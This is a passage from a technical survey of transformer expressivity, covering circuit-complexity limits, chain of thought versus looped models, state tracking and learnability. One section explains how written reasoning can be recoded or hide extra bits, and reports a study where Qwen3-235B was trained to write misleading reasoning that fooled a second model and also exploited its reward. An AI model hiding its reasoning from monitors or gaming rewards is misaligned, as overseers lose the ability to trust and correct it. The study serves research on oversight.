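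They also proved, more generally, that a log-precision model with (log n)ᵏ loops or latent thoughts reaches exactly TCᵏ, like the looped models of Svete and colleagues. A model that writes out the same number of steps stays within TCᵏ⁻¹, because a circuit can process the text in blocks of log n tokens, at constant depth per block, as in Li and colleagues' argument about short chains. Loops are therefore strictly stronger than the same number of written steps if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ, which is another unproved conjecture.

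Written steps have no advantage of this kind on problems with a single correct answer. Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped transformer with T loops can imitate T steps of chain of thought, if the model chooses its tokens deterministically. Counting one loop as equal to one written step understates the computation in a loop, because each loop reprocesses the whole text, while a written token adds one position and reuses the stored results for the rest. Xu and Sato answer that the waiting time is similar, because modern chips handle the extra arithmetic efficiently. A looped model also needs enough positions to hold everything it must remember at once, and looping doesn't add any.

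Chain of thought can be stronger than latent thought when a model picks its tokens at random. Each random choice feeds into later steps, so the model can run randomized algorithms. One such algorithm estimates how many settings of some yes-or-no variables satisfy at least one of a list of conditions. A latent model, as Xu and Sato define it, makes no random choices until it outputs a token. Assuming that efficient deterministic algorithms can't match randomized ones, they prove that chain of thought with polynomially many steps can produce some estimates of this kind that latent thought can't.

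That assumption is less secure than TC0 ≠ NC1. Many complexity theorists expect that a deterministic algorithm can always replace a randomized one with only polynomial overhead, and if a suitable form of that conjecture holds, this advantage of chain of thought disappears. A designer could also give a looped model random numbers as input.

Real systems can combine loops with written tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a model that performs L steps of a simulated machine for each token it writes. Within certain limits on L, this makes the visible chain L times shorter. With ten loops per token, a chain of 10,000 tokens becomes one of 1,000, and nine of every ten machine states never appear in the text. The construction starts with the input already loaded into the model's cache, and the paper reports no experiments, but it does show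 that the length of a chain need not measure how much sequential work the model did.

Practical results are mixed. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that one additional loop worked best, but that the extra loop brought only single-digit gains without written reasoning. Combining loops with written reasoning brought a larger gain than the sum of their separate effects.

Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, ran the clearest experiment on whether a path back to the early layers matters apart from the room that extra tokens provide. They modified a model with 4.2 billion parameters so that each token passes a vector to the next, where every layer, including the first, can read it. In this experiment, the change added about 3.6% more parameters. They then trained the modified model and an ordinary one on reasoning traces in which filler replaced 25% to 90% of the text. The two models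 were about equally accurate when they had to answer immediately. After about a thousand filler tokens, the modified model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 21% to 40%. Across six benchmarks, it gained 10 points, while the ordinary model lost about two. Setting the carried vector to zero at the filler positions removed the gain.

Both models saw the same meaningless symbols, so the difference came from the feedback path. The result comes from one training run of a small model, and it required a change to the architecture that the standard theorems do not cover. It is still a counterexample to the idea that long sequential reasoning has to produce readable text.

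### What the theorems require of the tokens

An ordinary transformer can feed results from later layers back to the first layer only through the tokens it writes. To solve a problem outside TC0, it must write tokens that depend on the input, because tokens that are the same for every input of a given length are filler. The tokens must also carry more than about log n bits in total, because the argument about short chains applies to any chain that carries less.

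The theorems don't specify how the tokens must encode this information. Suppose a transformer computes parity by writing the running result after each bit, so that for 1101 it writes "odd, even, even, odd". If we replace "odd" and "even" in its reasoning with two new tokens, "tulip" and "granite", that have the same input vectors and output weights, it writes "tulip, granite, granite, tulip" and then answers "odd" as before. The vectors inside the model and the number of steps are unchanged. The replacement would also work if "even" stood for odd and "odd" stood for even.

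Any chain of thought can be recoded like this if the vocabulary has spare tokens. A theorem about what some setting of the weights can compute therefore cannot imply that the written steps are readable or that they mean what they appear to mean, even if it proves that the model needs them.

Ordinary text also has spare capacity. Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, so recording their order takes about seven bits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has more than 800 tokens for each order, so a model could record the order with one token and use its choice among those 800 to store nearly ten more bits about something else.

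*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in abstract tokens that are not human language. The generated tokens in Zhou and Lu's proof are not human language either; they represent the states of a machine. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that written steps can be a necessary part of a model's computation but argues that they do not explain it unless researchers test their causal role.

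So whether a model's steps are readable depends on its training. Korbak and colleagues expect readable steps because models learn from human text. London and Kanade add that the reasoning in that text mostly proceeds one step at a time, so models learn to write meaningful steps and get little practice using filler.

Further training can weaken the link between words and meaning. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving math problems while writing reasoning that led a second model to the wrong answer. It learned to state the correct answer early, write a cue word such as "wait", continue with false reasoning to a false conclusion, and then give the earlier, correct answer as its final one.

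The same researchers tried and failed to get the model to hide its work in a subtler way. They gave it two questions and rewarded it for doing its work on one of them within its reasoning about the other. The model never did this and instead found ways to exploit the reward. In one version, it wrote empty text in place of the first piece of reasoning and still answered 96.5% of the target questions correctly. Replacing that text with a single random token made no difference.

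## From growing inputs to problems of fixed size

Even if true, the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 doesn't give a number of shuffles beyond which a single forward pass must fail to track the cups. It implies that every circuit family of constant depth and polynomial size fails at infinitely many lengths, but for a particular family those lengths could all be above a trillion. He and his colleagues want a limit that holds at every sufficiently large length, so they assume slightly more than the usual conjecture, but their assumption doesn't determine where "sufficiently large" begins either.

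At any single length, a shallow circuit can solve the problem with a lookup table. There are 120¹⁰²⁴, or about 10²¹²⁹, possible lists of 1,024 shuffles, and a circuit three levels deep can hold a row for each. Nobody could build this circuit, but the TC0 theorem doesn't exclude circuits of that size. For a model with 4,096 numbers per position, the n⁴⁰⁹⁶-row tables in the original proof have about 10¹²³³⁰ rows at this length, far more than the lookup table.

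Chiang's circuits are far smaller, but getting a threshold from them would also require proving the minimum size of a circuit for 1,024 shuffles at a given depth. The known lower bounds of this kind for threshold circuits are only slightly larger than n. Allender, Santhanam and colleagues (2012) call them "pathetic" in *Uniform Derandomization from Pathetic Lower Bounds*.

A circuit can also trade depth for size by dividing the 1,024 shuffles into blocks, looking up the combined effect of each block, and repeating the process on the results. Such a circuit is smaller than the giant table and shallower than the step-by-step method.

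| Rounds | Shuffles in a block | Rows in each lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 10²¹²⁹ |
| 2 | 32 | about 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 5 | 4 | about 207 million |
| 10 | 2 | 14,400 |

If the number of rounds is fixed, the tables grow faster than any polynomial as the list gets longer, so none of this contradicts the conjecture. But ten rounds with small tables are enough for 1,024 shuffles.

### Ten rounds for a thousand shuffles

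Combining neighboring shuffles in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds instead of n − 1 steps, or about 10 rounds for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. A transformer needs several layers per round to find each result's partner, combine the two and store the outcome. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024 have 32 and 80 layers, DeepSeek V3 has 61 and Qwen3-235B has 94. At four layers per round, a 61-layer model can complete 15 rounds.

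In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer can carry out this method. In their construction, every position starts active and holds one shuffle. In each round, every second active position reads the result from the active position before it, looks up the combination of that result and its own in a table, and stores it. The position it read from then becomes inactive. After three rounds, every eighth position holds the combined effect of eight shuffles. The last position collects any results left over when the length isn't a power of two.

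The number of layers per round depends on whether the model reuses its weights. If it runs the same block of layers in every round, it has to work out each time which positions are still active, by counting them and checking whether the count is even. This version takes eight layers per round and works at every length, as long as the number of rounds grows with log n. If each layer has its own weights, the pattern of active positions can be built in, and

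4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same formula covers every regular language. With 32 layers, such a model can follow 64 shuffles, and with 80 it can follow 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal's own figures, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding.)

Their second construction determines whether one room can be reached from another through corridors, some of which may be one-way. It first records which rooms can be reached from which others through at most one corridor. It then combines these routes. If B can be reached from A through at most one corridor, and C from B through at most one, then C can be reached from A through at most two. The next round combines routes of up to two corridors into routes of up to four, and so on. Each round doubles the distance and takes two layers. Preparation and readout take another 18 layers, so a 32-layer model can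 handle 128 rooms and an 80-layer model about two billion.

The second number is not realistic, because the construction also needs a filler token for every triple of rooms. Even 128 rooms require about two million filler tokens. A context window of 256,000 tokens has space for at most 63 rooms, so for this problem the context window limits the number of rooms before the number of layers does.

### Depth and length in trained models

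These constructions use weights that the researchers chose. To see what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles. They used only the 60 *even* rearrangements of five objects, those that take an even number of swaps, which are just as hard for TC0 as all 120. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they took the best training run and recorded the longest list on which accuracy was still at least 95%. The results fit the line

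layers = 4.8 · log₂(length) − 15.8

fairly well (r² = 0.93). On this line, six layers correspond to about 23 shuffles and 24 layers to about 310. Just under five extra layers double the length, close to the four per round in the construction.

Width helped much less. In six-layer models, doubling the number of values at each position added about seven shuffles. This agrees with the theory, in which a fixed-depth model stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length.

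If the line continued beyond 24 layers, a thousand shuffles would take 32 layers and a million would take 80. That is a long extrapolation, and a good fit doesn't by itself show that the models learned to combine shuffles in pairs. The line also depends on the setup. He et al. trained models on the same 60 shuffles, with the correct running result as a target at every position, and found that models with two, four and eight layers stayed at least 90% accurate for about 8, 30 and 110 shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives only about 31 for eight layers. The lists He et al. compared had at most 128 shuffles, so their eight-layer model might have managed more than 110 on longer lists.

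General-purpose language models do far worse on this task than small models trained for it. He and colleagues presented the shuffles to Qwen3 models as rotations of an object, with a table of what each rotation does. Without written steps, no model with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations, which take two rounds of pairing. The models did just as badly when the rotations came from solvable groups, for which TC0 circuits exist at every length. Neither the circuit bound nor a shortage of layers explains these failures, so the need for written steps here is model-specific.

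### Where pairing stops working

The pairing method works for cups because two shuffles in a row always amount to one of the same 120 shuffles. The result therefore takes about seven bits to store, no matter how many shuffles it combines.

Evaluating a circuit is different, because pairing can flatten a long, narrow circuit but not a wide one. If each level has m gates, a level turns m bits into m new bits. We could combine two levels before knowing the input, but in general the result is a table with 2ᵐ rows. That is 32 rows for five gates per level and about 10³⁰ for 100 gates.

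The rules problem differs from the corridors problem in a similar way. If every rule has a single condition, such as "if A then B", the facts correspond to rooms and the rules to one-way corridors, so the doubling method works. If a rule requires two facts at once, whether A leads to Z can depend on which other facts are established along the way, and the chain from A to Z has no short summary.

Nobody knows a shallow method for problems that are complete for P. The class NC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth (log n)ᵏ for some constant k, and most theorists expect it to be smaller than P. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and (log n)ᵏ repetitions of a block of layers can solve exactly the problems in NC. If NC differs from P, even these models can't solve P-complete problems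 such as evaluating arbitrary circuits.

NC ≠ P is another unproved statement about growth, so it gives no threshold either. But the best available constructions already differ greatly at practical sizes. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier transformer for evaluating circuits uses two layers for each level of the circuit.

| Layers in the model | Cup shuffles it can follow | Circuit levels it can evaluate |
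|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 16 |
| 61 | 16,384 | 30 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 40 |
| 94 | about 4.2 million | 47 |

These numbers are what an idealized transformer could achieve with suitable weights, and a better construction might raise them. Going from 61 layers to 80 multiplies the number of shuffles by 16 but adds only ten circuit levels. A circuit with 1,000 levels would need 2,000 layers by this method, while a model that writes down the value of each gate can evaluate the circuit without extra layers.

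The practical case for written steps is therefore much stronger for circuit evaluation than for the cups, although the cups are the standard example in papers on this subject. The known methods for the cups fit inside existing models at almost any length a user would try, but no known method fits for circuits that are a few hundred levels deep and too wide for pairing to work.

### Random inputs

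All these results concern the hardest inputs of each length. Users care more about typical inputs, and problems that are equally hard in the worst case can differ greatly in average difficulty.

For the cups, random lists are as hard as the worst ones. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer on 90% of random lists, and we want the answer for one particular list, perhaps one of those it gets wrong. Take the list "shift, weave, shift" and choose three random shuffles a, b and c. Then replace the list with these three shuffles:

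1. shift, then a
2. undo a, then weave, then b
3. undo b, then shift, then c

Each line is a single shuffle, since any sequence of shuffles amounts to one. Applied in order, they have the same effect as the original list followed by c, because a and b cancel. Whatever the original list was, each of the three shuffles in the new list is equally likely to be any of the 120, independently of the other two. The circuit therefore has a 90% chance of being right about the new list, and undoing c turns its answer into the answer for the original list.

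We can make an error as unlikely as we want by repeating this with fresh random shuffles and taking a majority vote. Even if the circuit is right only 60% of the time, a vote over 101 disguised copies is right at least 97% of the time. If the number of copies is a large enough multiple of n, the chance of error on any given list falls below 1 in 120ⁿ. Since there are only 120ⁿ lists, some fixed choice of the shuffles must work for all of them, and we can build that choice into the circuit.

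Disguising the list, undoing the disguise and taking the vote add only a constant number of levels to the circuit. So if TC0 circuits could solve 60% of random lists at every length, they could solve every list, and TC0 would equal NC1. Allender and colleagues give the full argument for a related yes-or-no problem, using 10,000 copies for each shuffle in the list.

A majority vote can fail when a circuit is right less than half the time. He and colleagues handle this case by comparing the whole distribution of answers with a stored pattern of the circuit's typical errors. They show that if the shuffles come from the 60 even rearrangements, no TC0 circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long random lists, a result that goes back to *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014). With all 120 shuffles, a circuit can tell whether the final order is even or odd by counting the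 odd shuffles in the list. This rules out half the possible orders and raises the circuit's best accuracy from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60.

Changing how the lists are drawn can remove the difficulty. He et al. consider a distribution in which nearly every list has at most three entries that move any cups. A TC0 circuit can find those entries and combine them, so it is right on nearly every list, although the worst-case problem is as hard as before.

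Deciding whether two rooms are connected is usually easy in random networks as well. If each pair of 1,000 rooms is joined by a corridor with probability 1%, each room has about ten corridors and almost every such network is in one piece. A program that always answers "connected" is then right about 99.99% of the time without looking at the corridors. If the probability is 0.05% instead, most rooms have one corridor or none, and "not connected" is right about 99.9% of the time. Hard examples need long, thin routes that a program can't detect by looking only near the two rooms, such as Mirtaheri and colleagues' pair of separate paths.

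Even circuit evaluation can be easy on random inputs. Suppose a circuit has many gates on each level, and each gate takes two random outputs from the level before and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. If half the input bits are 1, then about 75% of the gates on the first level output 1, about 44% on the second and about 81% on the third. The swings grow until fewer than one gate in a thousand outputs 1 on the twelfth level and nearly all do on the thirteenth. From then on, we can predict a gate's output from whether its level is odd or even, without evaluating the circuit. A benchmark of such randomly wired circuits would be a very poor test of whether a model can do deep sequential work.

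A worst-case theorem excludes only perfect accuracy, so for most tasks a model could still answer 99% of questions correctly in one pass. He and his colleagues note that nobody knows the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on the math benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME. For the cups, though, imperfect accuracy can be made nearly perfect. If a model could solve 60% of random lists of 1,000 shuffles in one pass, a program could run it on many disguised copies of a given list at once and almost always get the right answer, without a chain of thought. The disguising works at each length separately, so it doesn't depend on what happens as lists grow.

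### What n is for a bug report

In the theorems, n is the length of the input in tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that n isn't a property of the transformer, since the same model accepts inputs of many lengths. For a real task, the number of tokens can be far larger or smaller than the number of steps that depend on one another.

A bug report might come with 40,000 tokens of code and logs, and the cause might be a variable that changes 12 times before the crash. If a model can pick out those 12 changes in parallel, and each pair of changes can be combined into one that is just as simple, four rounds of pairing are enough to find the variable's final value. The other tokens add to the parallel search without adding more rounds.

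Conversely, a short prompt can specify a very long computation. A program of about 30 tokens can square a number, add 1 and take the remainder after division by a large prime, and repeat this a million times. Each result depends on the one before, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. Adding one digit to the loop count makes the computation ten times longer but the prompt at most one token longer. The number of steps can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so the polynomial number of written steps allowed in the theorems may not be enough for such programs either.

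Notation can also determine whether a problem takes one lookup or a chain of them. Huang and colleagues list chess, following characters in a story and executing code among the practical tasks that involve tracking a changing state. Suppose the record of a chess game gives the piece and both squares for each move, as in "knight from g1 to f3". Apart from special cases such as castling, a model can find out what stands on f3 by looking up the latest move that mentions f3. If the record gives only the squares, the latest move might show only that a piece arrived from g1. The model then has to find out what stood on g1 before that, and perhaps trace the piece back through many earlier moves.

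Circuit classes also apply to families of problems, while a lawyer has a single contract. Suppose its clauses have the form "if this and that, then the other", and the longest chain from the facts to the conclusion has six links. We could place the contract in a family where the number of clauses grows but chains never exceed six links. A shallow circuit can solve that whole family by applying all the rules in parallel six times. We could equally place it in a family where chains grow with the number of clauses, which is the rules problem and complete for P. Nothing in the contract's text determines which family to use. For this contract, the useful facts are that the longest chain has six links and that the model has, say, 61 layers.

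## Shortcut solutions that models learn

A 61-layer model has enough layers to follow six links between clauses in a contract one after another, but it may learn a shortcut instead. Researchers use the word "shortcut" for two very different things. One is an *exact parallel algorithm*, which is correct on every input up to some size and needs fewer sequential steps than the usual procedure. For example, the model might combine clauses in parallel and finish in fewer rounds than there are links. The other is a *rule of thumb*, which is correct on inputs that resemble the training data but unreliable elsewhere. The model might, for instance, rely on a phrase that usually appeared in its training data when the conclusion held.

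### Parallel algorithms for sequential machines

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies exact parallel algorithms for finite automata, such as the one that tracks the five cups. The obvious way for a transformer to run an automaton on T inputs is to use T layers, one per input. The paper defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than T, and looks for shortcuts of polynomial width, which excludes giant lookup tables.

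Every automaton has a shortcut with about log T layers, by the same pairing method that works for the cups. Many also have one with a constant number of layers. The proof of the constant-layer result uses a 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, by which any automaton can be broken into simple components. If the automaton contains no group like the shuffles of five cups, it needs only two types of component: counters, which add up their inputs and wrap around like a clock, and memory cells, which hold a value until an input overwrites it.

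A single transformer layer can run either a counter or a memory cell. For a counter, attention averages over the inputs to get a total, and the feed-forward network converts the total into a remainder. For a memory cell, attention looks up the most recent input that overwrote it. The number of components that must run in sequence depends on how many states the automaton has, but not on T.

The carry in addition acts as a memory cell. A column whose digits add up to 9 leaves it unchanged, and any other column overwrites it. In 3,476 + 2,527, the tens and the hundreds both add up to 9, so the carry into the thousands depends on the units, where 6 + 7 is 13. A transformer can attend directly to the units column without computing the carries in between.

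Some automata have even shallower solutions than this theorem provides. One example tracks a person who walks along a row of rooms, moving one room left or right at a time and staying put when a wall is in the way. With a small change to the architecture, two layers are enough to find the person's room, however long the row is. The model finds when the person was last at a wall, then counts the moves since then.

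Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with 100 inputs per sequence and no written steps. For every automaton, including the five cups, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The models were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize the task. More complicated automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they went on. For the row of rooms, some attention heads focused on the walker's latest visit to a wall, as in the proof, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that the models follow their constructions in general.

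### When an exact algorithm is only partly learned

The same models did badly on unfamiliar inputs, so the parallel algorithms they had learned were in effect rules of thumb. For parity, the training strings had about as many 1s as 0s, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from half. The likely reason is that attention counts the 1s correctly, but the feed-forward network has to learn separately which counts are odd. A random string of 100 bits has 75 or more 1s only about once in 3.5 million strings, so a training set of a million strings probably contains none.

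Accuracy also dropped on strings longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did a transformer that wrote down each state and gave more attention to recent tokens. For parity, which is in TC0, writing down steps helped because the model could learn one small update and reuse it instead of learning a separate answer for each count.

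### Algorithms found inside trained models

High accuracy doesn't reveal which algorithm a model uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for it inside Pythia and GPT-2 models that they had trained to follow 100 shuffles of three or five cups in one pass. They considered four candidates:

- applying the shuffles one at a time, with one layer for each
- combining them in pairs
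- a constant-depth method, which is known only for three cups
- a mixed method that first works out whether the final order is even or odd and then finds the rest by pairing

Activation patching, which overwrites part of a model's internal activity, should give different results for each candidate. Li, Guo and Andreas took two lists, A and B, that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on B, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at the first t positions with those from A. If the answer switched to A's, the later layers were still using information from those positions. If a model works through the shuffles one at a time, the information moves forward one position per layer. With pairing, the distance doubles at each layer, so the number of early positions that no longer matter grows exponentially.

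They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the final order from the last position's vector at each layer. If the model uses pairing, the longest list for which the probes work should roughly double from one layer to the next.

With both techniques, the models consistently showed signs of either pairing or the mixed method. They showed no sign of one-at-a-time tracking, and none of the constant-depth method even for three cups. In the models that used the mixed method, some early attention heads attended almost exclusively to odd shuffles, as expected if they were counting them. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Models that used plain pairing generally did better on longer lists.

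Li, Guo and Andreas point out that these traces are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm. Still, there is good evidence that a trained transformer can compute the result of a hundred dependent steps in a few parallel rounds.

Smaller models can learn only a partial solution. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained mostly four-layer transformers on similar tasks. After a short stretch of exact tracking, the models could identify only the class of orders that contained the true one, and they spread their predictions evenly across that class. When all shuffles are allowed, the two classes are the even orders and the odd orders.

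| Task | Possible orders | Orders in each class | Accuracy expected from guessing within the class | Measured accuracy when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shuffles of three cups | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even shuffles of four cups | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| All shuffles of four cups | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All shuffles of five cups | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

A model that counts how often each shuffle occurs, ignoring their order, can work out these classes and nothing more. As expected, rearranging the earlier shuffles barely changed the predictions. Such a model doesn't follow the sequence at all, but on all shuffles of four cups it is right twice as often as chance, which might look like half-learned tracking.

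More training helped little. After five million updates, one model could follow four cups for only nine shuffles. TC0 circuits can follow four cups through lists of any length, so the circuit bound doesn't explain this failure. Having too few layers might explain it, since four layers with one round of pairing each could combine at most 16 shuffles. Changing the format doesn't necessarily help either. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented shuffles as lines of code with occasional print statements that reveal the state, and transformers still failed where some recurrent networks succeeded.

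### Matching familiar pieces

The best-known evidence that models learn rules of thumb comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. The paper represented each solution as a graph linking each intermediate result to the results it depends on. It then checked how often the whole computation leading to each intermediate result had appeared in the training data. These computations had appeared much more often when the model solved the problem than when it got the problem wrong. The paper concluded that the models were mostly matching pieces of computation they had seen before.

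A version of GPT-3 trained on about 1.8 million multiplication problems was nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones, even when it learned to write out the steps. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written steps with at least one error, so those steps can't have been the full source of the answers.

The accuracy figures are out of date. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit products right, whereas GPT-5.5, in the filler experiments described earlier, got 98.5% of four-digit products right without written steps. Dziri and colleagues noted that transformers can express all the tasks they tested, so the old failures came from training, not from a limit of the architecture.

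*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching precisely enough to predict individual successes and failures. In its basic task, a random table maps the first two symbols of an input to a hidden intermediate result, and a second random table maps that result and a third symbol to the answer. If "AB" and "CD" always lead to the same answer in the training data when the same third symbol follows, a model can treat them as interchangeable. Having seen the answer to "ABE", it can then give the same answer to "CDE". Chang and colleagues call an input *covered* if such substitutions connect it to a training example.

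Accuracy on inputs that weren't covered stayed at chance, 1 in 50, however long training lasted. Accuracy on covered inputs rose with the number of examples that supported the substitution. Doubling the number of symbols multiplied the training data required by about 4.8, both for models with 68 million parameters and for models with 1.5 billion. The task takes only two lookups, so an eight-layer model has plenty of depth for it, and the limit comes from the data.

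This confirms Dziri and colleagues' finding that matching has a boundary, but revises the rest of their account. Inside the boundary, the models represented pairs like "AB" and "CD" by similar internal vectors, so they had in effect computed the hidden intermediate result rather than merely recalled answers. The tables were deliberately random to leave nothing else to learn. In ordinary arithmetic, a model can also exploit regularities such as a × b = b × a, which may take it beyond the boundary.

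### Both kinds of shortcut in one model

The same weights can also contain both an exact algorithm and a competing rule of thumb. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to say which rooms are connected in random networks of 20 rooms. The models were almost perfect on new networks of the same kind. But they got almost no networks completely right when the rooms formed two separate chains of ten, or two separate clusters of ten with every room connected to all the others in its cluster.

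The models had enough layers for the chains. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyzed, each layer can join three known routes, tripling the length of the routes it can cover. Two layers can therefore cover nine corridors, the length of a chain of ten rooms. But the models had learned to rely on how many corridors each room has. In a random network, two rooms with many corridors are usually connected, but they are not if they belong to separate clusters.

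Ye and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, the training data determines which method the model learns. If two connected rooms are too far apart for the model's layers, the exact algorithm wrongly answers "not connected", while counting corridors may give the right answer. Too many such examples therefore strengthen the counting rule. When the researchers removed networks with routes longer than nine corridors from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the two chains. A model trained only on very short routes failed on longer ones.

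### What a correct answer implies

A correct answer without written steps does not necessarily refute any theorem. A model that follows 100 shuffles in a single pass may be combining them in pairs, and one that counts connections can score nearly 100% on random networks without solving the connectivity problem. The theorems concern every input of every length, which no benchmark can test.

A task doesn't necessarily need sequential work just because its textbook method is sequential. Multi-digit addition, for example, is in AC0, and the memory-cell method finds all the carries at once. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly lists addition among the things that constant-depth transformers can't compute. The survey also cites experiments in which models made more mistakes around carries and seemed to match new sums to similar ones from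 training. Those mistakes are evidence about what the models learned, but they don't show that addition requires more than constant depth.

Checking whether a route exists can also be easy if the network has a suitable structure. Suppose that every corridor in a building is one-way and runs either north or east along a grid. From any room, you can reach the rooms that are no farther south or west, and no others. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) points out that a model that has learned the rooms' coordinates can answer by comparing them, without any search. If the network instead consists of separate one-way chains, a single coordinate per room isn't enough, because comparing two rooms from different chains would wrongly suggest that one can be reached from the other.

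*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes much of transformers' success with stories, games and code to their ability to reread the whole input, which often lets them look up the current state in the text instead of updating it step by step. The chess record that names each piece allows this kind of lookup.

### Telling the two kinds apart

The most common test for a shortcut is to give the model longer inputs, but a model that has learned an exact algorithm can fail it too. An algorithm that combines shuffles in pairs, for example, can handle at most 128 shuffles in seven rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas's models were reliable up to about their training length, and their accuracy then dropped steeply, although their internal activity looked like a real algorithm. Writing out steps doesn't guarantee success on longer inputs either. Huang and colleagues proved that when a one-layer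 transformer learns to track a single cup by writing down the cup's position after each shuffle, ordinary training lets it handle inputs only up to a constant multiple of the training length. This is because many different shuffles move a cup between the same two positions, which dilutes the model's attention. Further training on the model's own longer chains can double the length it handles at each stage.

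Testing inputs of a familiar length on which the two methods disagree is often more informative. Examples are the two chains and the two clusters for connectivity, and strings of mostly 1s for parity. For the cups, an evaluator can use the disguise from the argument about random lists. An exact algorithm should do equally well on a list and its disguised copies, while a rule that depends on features of familiar lists should do worse on either the original or the copies.

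Evaluators can also withhold specific parts of the task during training. Lee (2026), in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, excluded certain ordered pairs of moves from the training lists and then required them in the test, so that no model could have memorized their combined effect. A recurrent network designed for state tracking trained on lists of eight moves and made no errors on test lists of up to 1,048,576 moves, while the standard models it was compared with scored near the floor. Withholding parts of a task is harder with a model trained on the internet, because nobody knows everything in its training data. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) warns that apparent progress on chains of facts may partly reflect names that often occur together in training text.

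Looking inside a model can settle cases that its answers leave open, but a probe can't show whether the model uses the information it finds. Patching tests this by copying part of the internal state from one input into another and checking whether the predictions change to match. Zhang and Li patched a few components of the state in recurrent networks that were tracking which of 20 classes the order of five cups belonged to. At least 90% of the next 50 predictions then followed the copied class.

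Both methods depend on knowing what to look for. Chang and colleagues changed their task so that the second symbol affected the answer both directly and through the hidden intermediate result. After very long training, a model reached 96% accuracy, but it represented the same intermediate result differently for each value of the second symbol. A probe that looks for a single representation would find almost nothing, even when the model answers correctly.

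## Problems that fit in one pass but are not learned without steps

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is well inside TC0 because a shallow threshold circuit can compute it. Yet transformers often fail to learn parity from strings and answers alone, and learn it easily when they write down a running result. The problem in such cases is *learnability*, meaning whether training on realistic data and compute finds the right weights, and the TC0 bound has no bearing on that.

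### How few layers parity takes

Two layers are the minimum for parity. Chiang and Cholak's transformer from 2022 has two, and Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that one is not enough. Their proof compares functions by *average sensitivity*, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. On strings of 100 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of about 8, because in most strings no single flip can change which bit is in the majority. Parity has the highest possible value, 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

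In a one-layer transformer, each attention head outputs ratios of weighted sums of the bits. The model's yes-or-no answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree doesn't grow with the input length n. Kane proved in 2014 that the average sensitivity of such a function grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, while that of parity grows as n.

The earlier two-layer constructions use features that practical transformers lack. Chiang and Cholak's construction requires the length of the whole input to be available at every position, and another requires hard attention. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use ordinary softmax attention, with or without masking, but need two more layers. Their model attends to the position whose number equals the count of 1s. The string 1101 has three 1s, so the model attends to position 3, whose encoding records that 3 is odd.

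Attention produces averages, so most of the construction is devoted to converting the proportion of 1s into a position. The attention score is highest at the position whose index equals the number of 1s, and its margin over every other position grows at least as fast as n⁶, so softmax puts almost all its weight there. This works only if 1s make up a small share of the string, so the first layer divides the bits among a fixed number of groups. The model then computes the parity of each group in parallel and combines the results.

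These weights would be hard to use in practice. The position encodings include the tenth power of the position number, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, and the scores depend on small corrections to ratios of such numbers. A 16-bit format would round those corrections away.

### Steep, isolated solutions

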